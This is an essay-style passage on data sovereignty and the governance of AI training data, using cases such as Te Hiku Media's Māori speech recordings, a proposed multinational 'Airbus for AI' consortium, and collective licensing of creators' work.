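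Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, including what is collected and who may reuse it. Governments have long used statistics to manage these peoples, often to their harm. Indigenous peoples also need trustworthy data to govern themselves. Some complain that official statistics leave them out, so they don't always want less data.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data about a people should benefit that people, the people should decide who uses it, and users should be accountable for how they use it and respect the people's rights and wellbeing. The alliance wrote them to complement FAIR, an earlier standard for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.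 A free, well-labelled online recording of a funeral chant could satisfy FAIR and still violate CARE if the people whose chant it is had never agreed to share it.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. It had decades of recordings of elders who had grown up speaking Māori, and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used these recordings to build a speech recognition model. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and wrote a licence that permits only uses that benefit Māori. When an American company, Lionbridge, offered to pay for Māori recordings, Te Hiku refused.

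This is a claim to exclude and manage, so a share of the revenue wouldn't satisfy it. It also counters the argument that copying takes nothing away. New Zealand's schools once punished children for speaking Māori. If a foreign company now sells Māori lessons using a model that teaches bad pronunciation, the speakers still have all their recordings but have lost some control over how the next generation speaks. On this view, open access can be a wrong in itself because it lets outsiders make decisions that belong to the people.

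Te Hiku could protect only the recordings it held. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours with Māori speech. People at Te Hiku objected, but their licence didn't cover that audio.

A broader right would raise the question of who may exercise it. Te Hiku belongs to the tribes of the far north, but people speak Māori all over New Zealand and in Australia. A young programmer from another tribe might want to publish recordings of her own voice for anyone to use. Te Hiku's licence doesn't stop her, but a law that gave Māori authorities control over all Māori speech would. Fia and van Maanen warn that policies built on what a community supposedly shares can harm vulnerable minorities inside it. I think the programmer's claim to her own voice is stronger than the tribe's, though it would be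 weaker if she wanted to publish her grandmother's prayers.

Companies and governments can also invent a community that suits them, which Fia and van Maanen call "community-washing". Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a Google sister company's plan for a district full of sensors, which included a scheme for governing the data on the city's behalf. They think the scheme failed because it assumed the city's many communities wanted the same things. The company blamed the pandemic when it cancelled the project in 2020. But it is hard to see who could have spoken for a community made up of everyone who walked past a sensor.

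### Ten governments and one model

Alliances of governments can pay for their own models, so they don't need to claim anybody else's. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster for it about $21 billion. Ten countries could split the cost of the training run at $660 million each, and each country could then pay for its own use of the model.

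Partners could contribute money, chips, data or researchers. Researchers may be their best asset, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. In return, members would get guaranteed access to the model and a say in how the partnership runs. Founding members could have fuller rights than countries that join only as research partners. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that licensing rights and access might grow with each member's contribution, as in CERN's system of proportional contributions.

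Dividing access in proportion to contributions works better for chips than for weights. If Canada contributes four times as much as Portugal, it seems fair to give Canada four times as much running time, since time used by one country is unavailable to the other. Both countries can use the same weights at once, so the main reason to give Portugal a more restrictive licence to them would be to discourage countries from contributing as little as possible. The partners would also have to decide how many chips a famous researcher is worth, but they can at least negotiate this before they start.

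Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private laboratory for countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and European states. The title refers to the aircraft maker that European governments created because no single European company could compete with Boeing. Airbus also shows that a member country can leave and return, since the British government withdrew in 1969 and British Aerospace joined as a 20 per cent partner ten years later.

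Airbus isn't a very good example of public ownership. Private investors now own about three quarters of it, and the French, German and Spanish governments own most of the rest. The founding countries got factories, jobs and a supplier that the US government doesn't control, but their citizens pay the same air fares as everyone else. An Airbus for AI could bring its member countries similar benefits, which may be what they want most, without giving their citizens a share of the income or cheap access to the model.

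Citizens would also have little influence over it. A Dutch voter who disliked the laboratory's plans would have to persuade a minister, who would have to persuade nine other governments. Abecassis and colleagues want to give the project's leaders enough freedom to act quickly, because slow consensus has hampered earlier international projects. That freedom probably would speed up decisions, but it would leave the voter with even less say.

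### A boat on the beach

A group can agree on how to divide an asset among its members, but that agreement doesn't settle whether outsiders have a claim to it. Ten governments can agree on who owns what share of their model, but they would train it mostly on public data from the web, like everyone else. If OpenAI owes the translator in Lima something for learning from her work, so does the alliance. Similarly, when a cooperative sells its members' genetic data, their brothers and sisters may also have a claim, because they share much of that DNA but never joined.

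The people who can organise most easily often need it least; publishers, for example, have lawyers, and governments have supercomputers. Fia and van Maanen criticise lists of options for governing data because the lists are based on the assumption that everyone can take part, which is least likely to be true of the most disadvantaged. An illustrator in Lagos who has never heard of a licensing scheme may have contributed as much to an image generator as one in London who joined the scheme, and her claim is just as good even though nobody is pressing it.

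The Nordic countries have a partial solution in extended collective licensing, which they have used since the 1960s. An organisation that represents enough authors in a field can also license the work of non-members, who are entitled to payment and can usually opt out. This would help the illustrator if the organisation could find her, but an organisation that can't find her has little reason to keep looking, since its members could spend her payment.

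People also belong to several groups at once. For example, a Māori poet who lives in Sydney might belong to an authors' society and have recorded her poems for a tribal archive. She might receive a royalty from the society, benefit from a fund her tribe runs and collect a dividend as a resident of Australia. She can fairly receive all three if each has a separate basis, just as an employee of a company can also own its shares. But if the society and the tribe both charged for the same recording, the AI company could reasonably object to paying twice.

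Control is harder to share than money. If the society licenses the poet's recording to an AI company and the tribe forbids its use for training, only one of them can get its way. Legally, the decision would probably fall to the copyright owner, who may be the poet, her publisher or the archive. If she owns the copyright and sides with the society, the tribe can object that the poem draws on songs that were never hers alone to sell. She can reply that she wrote it and never agreed to let the tribe decide. She could resign from the society over such a disagreement, but not from the tribe.
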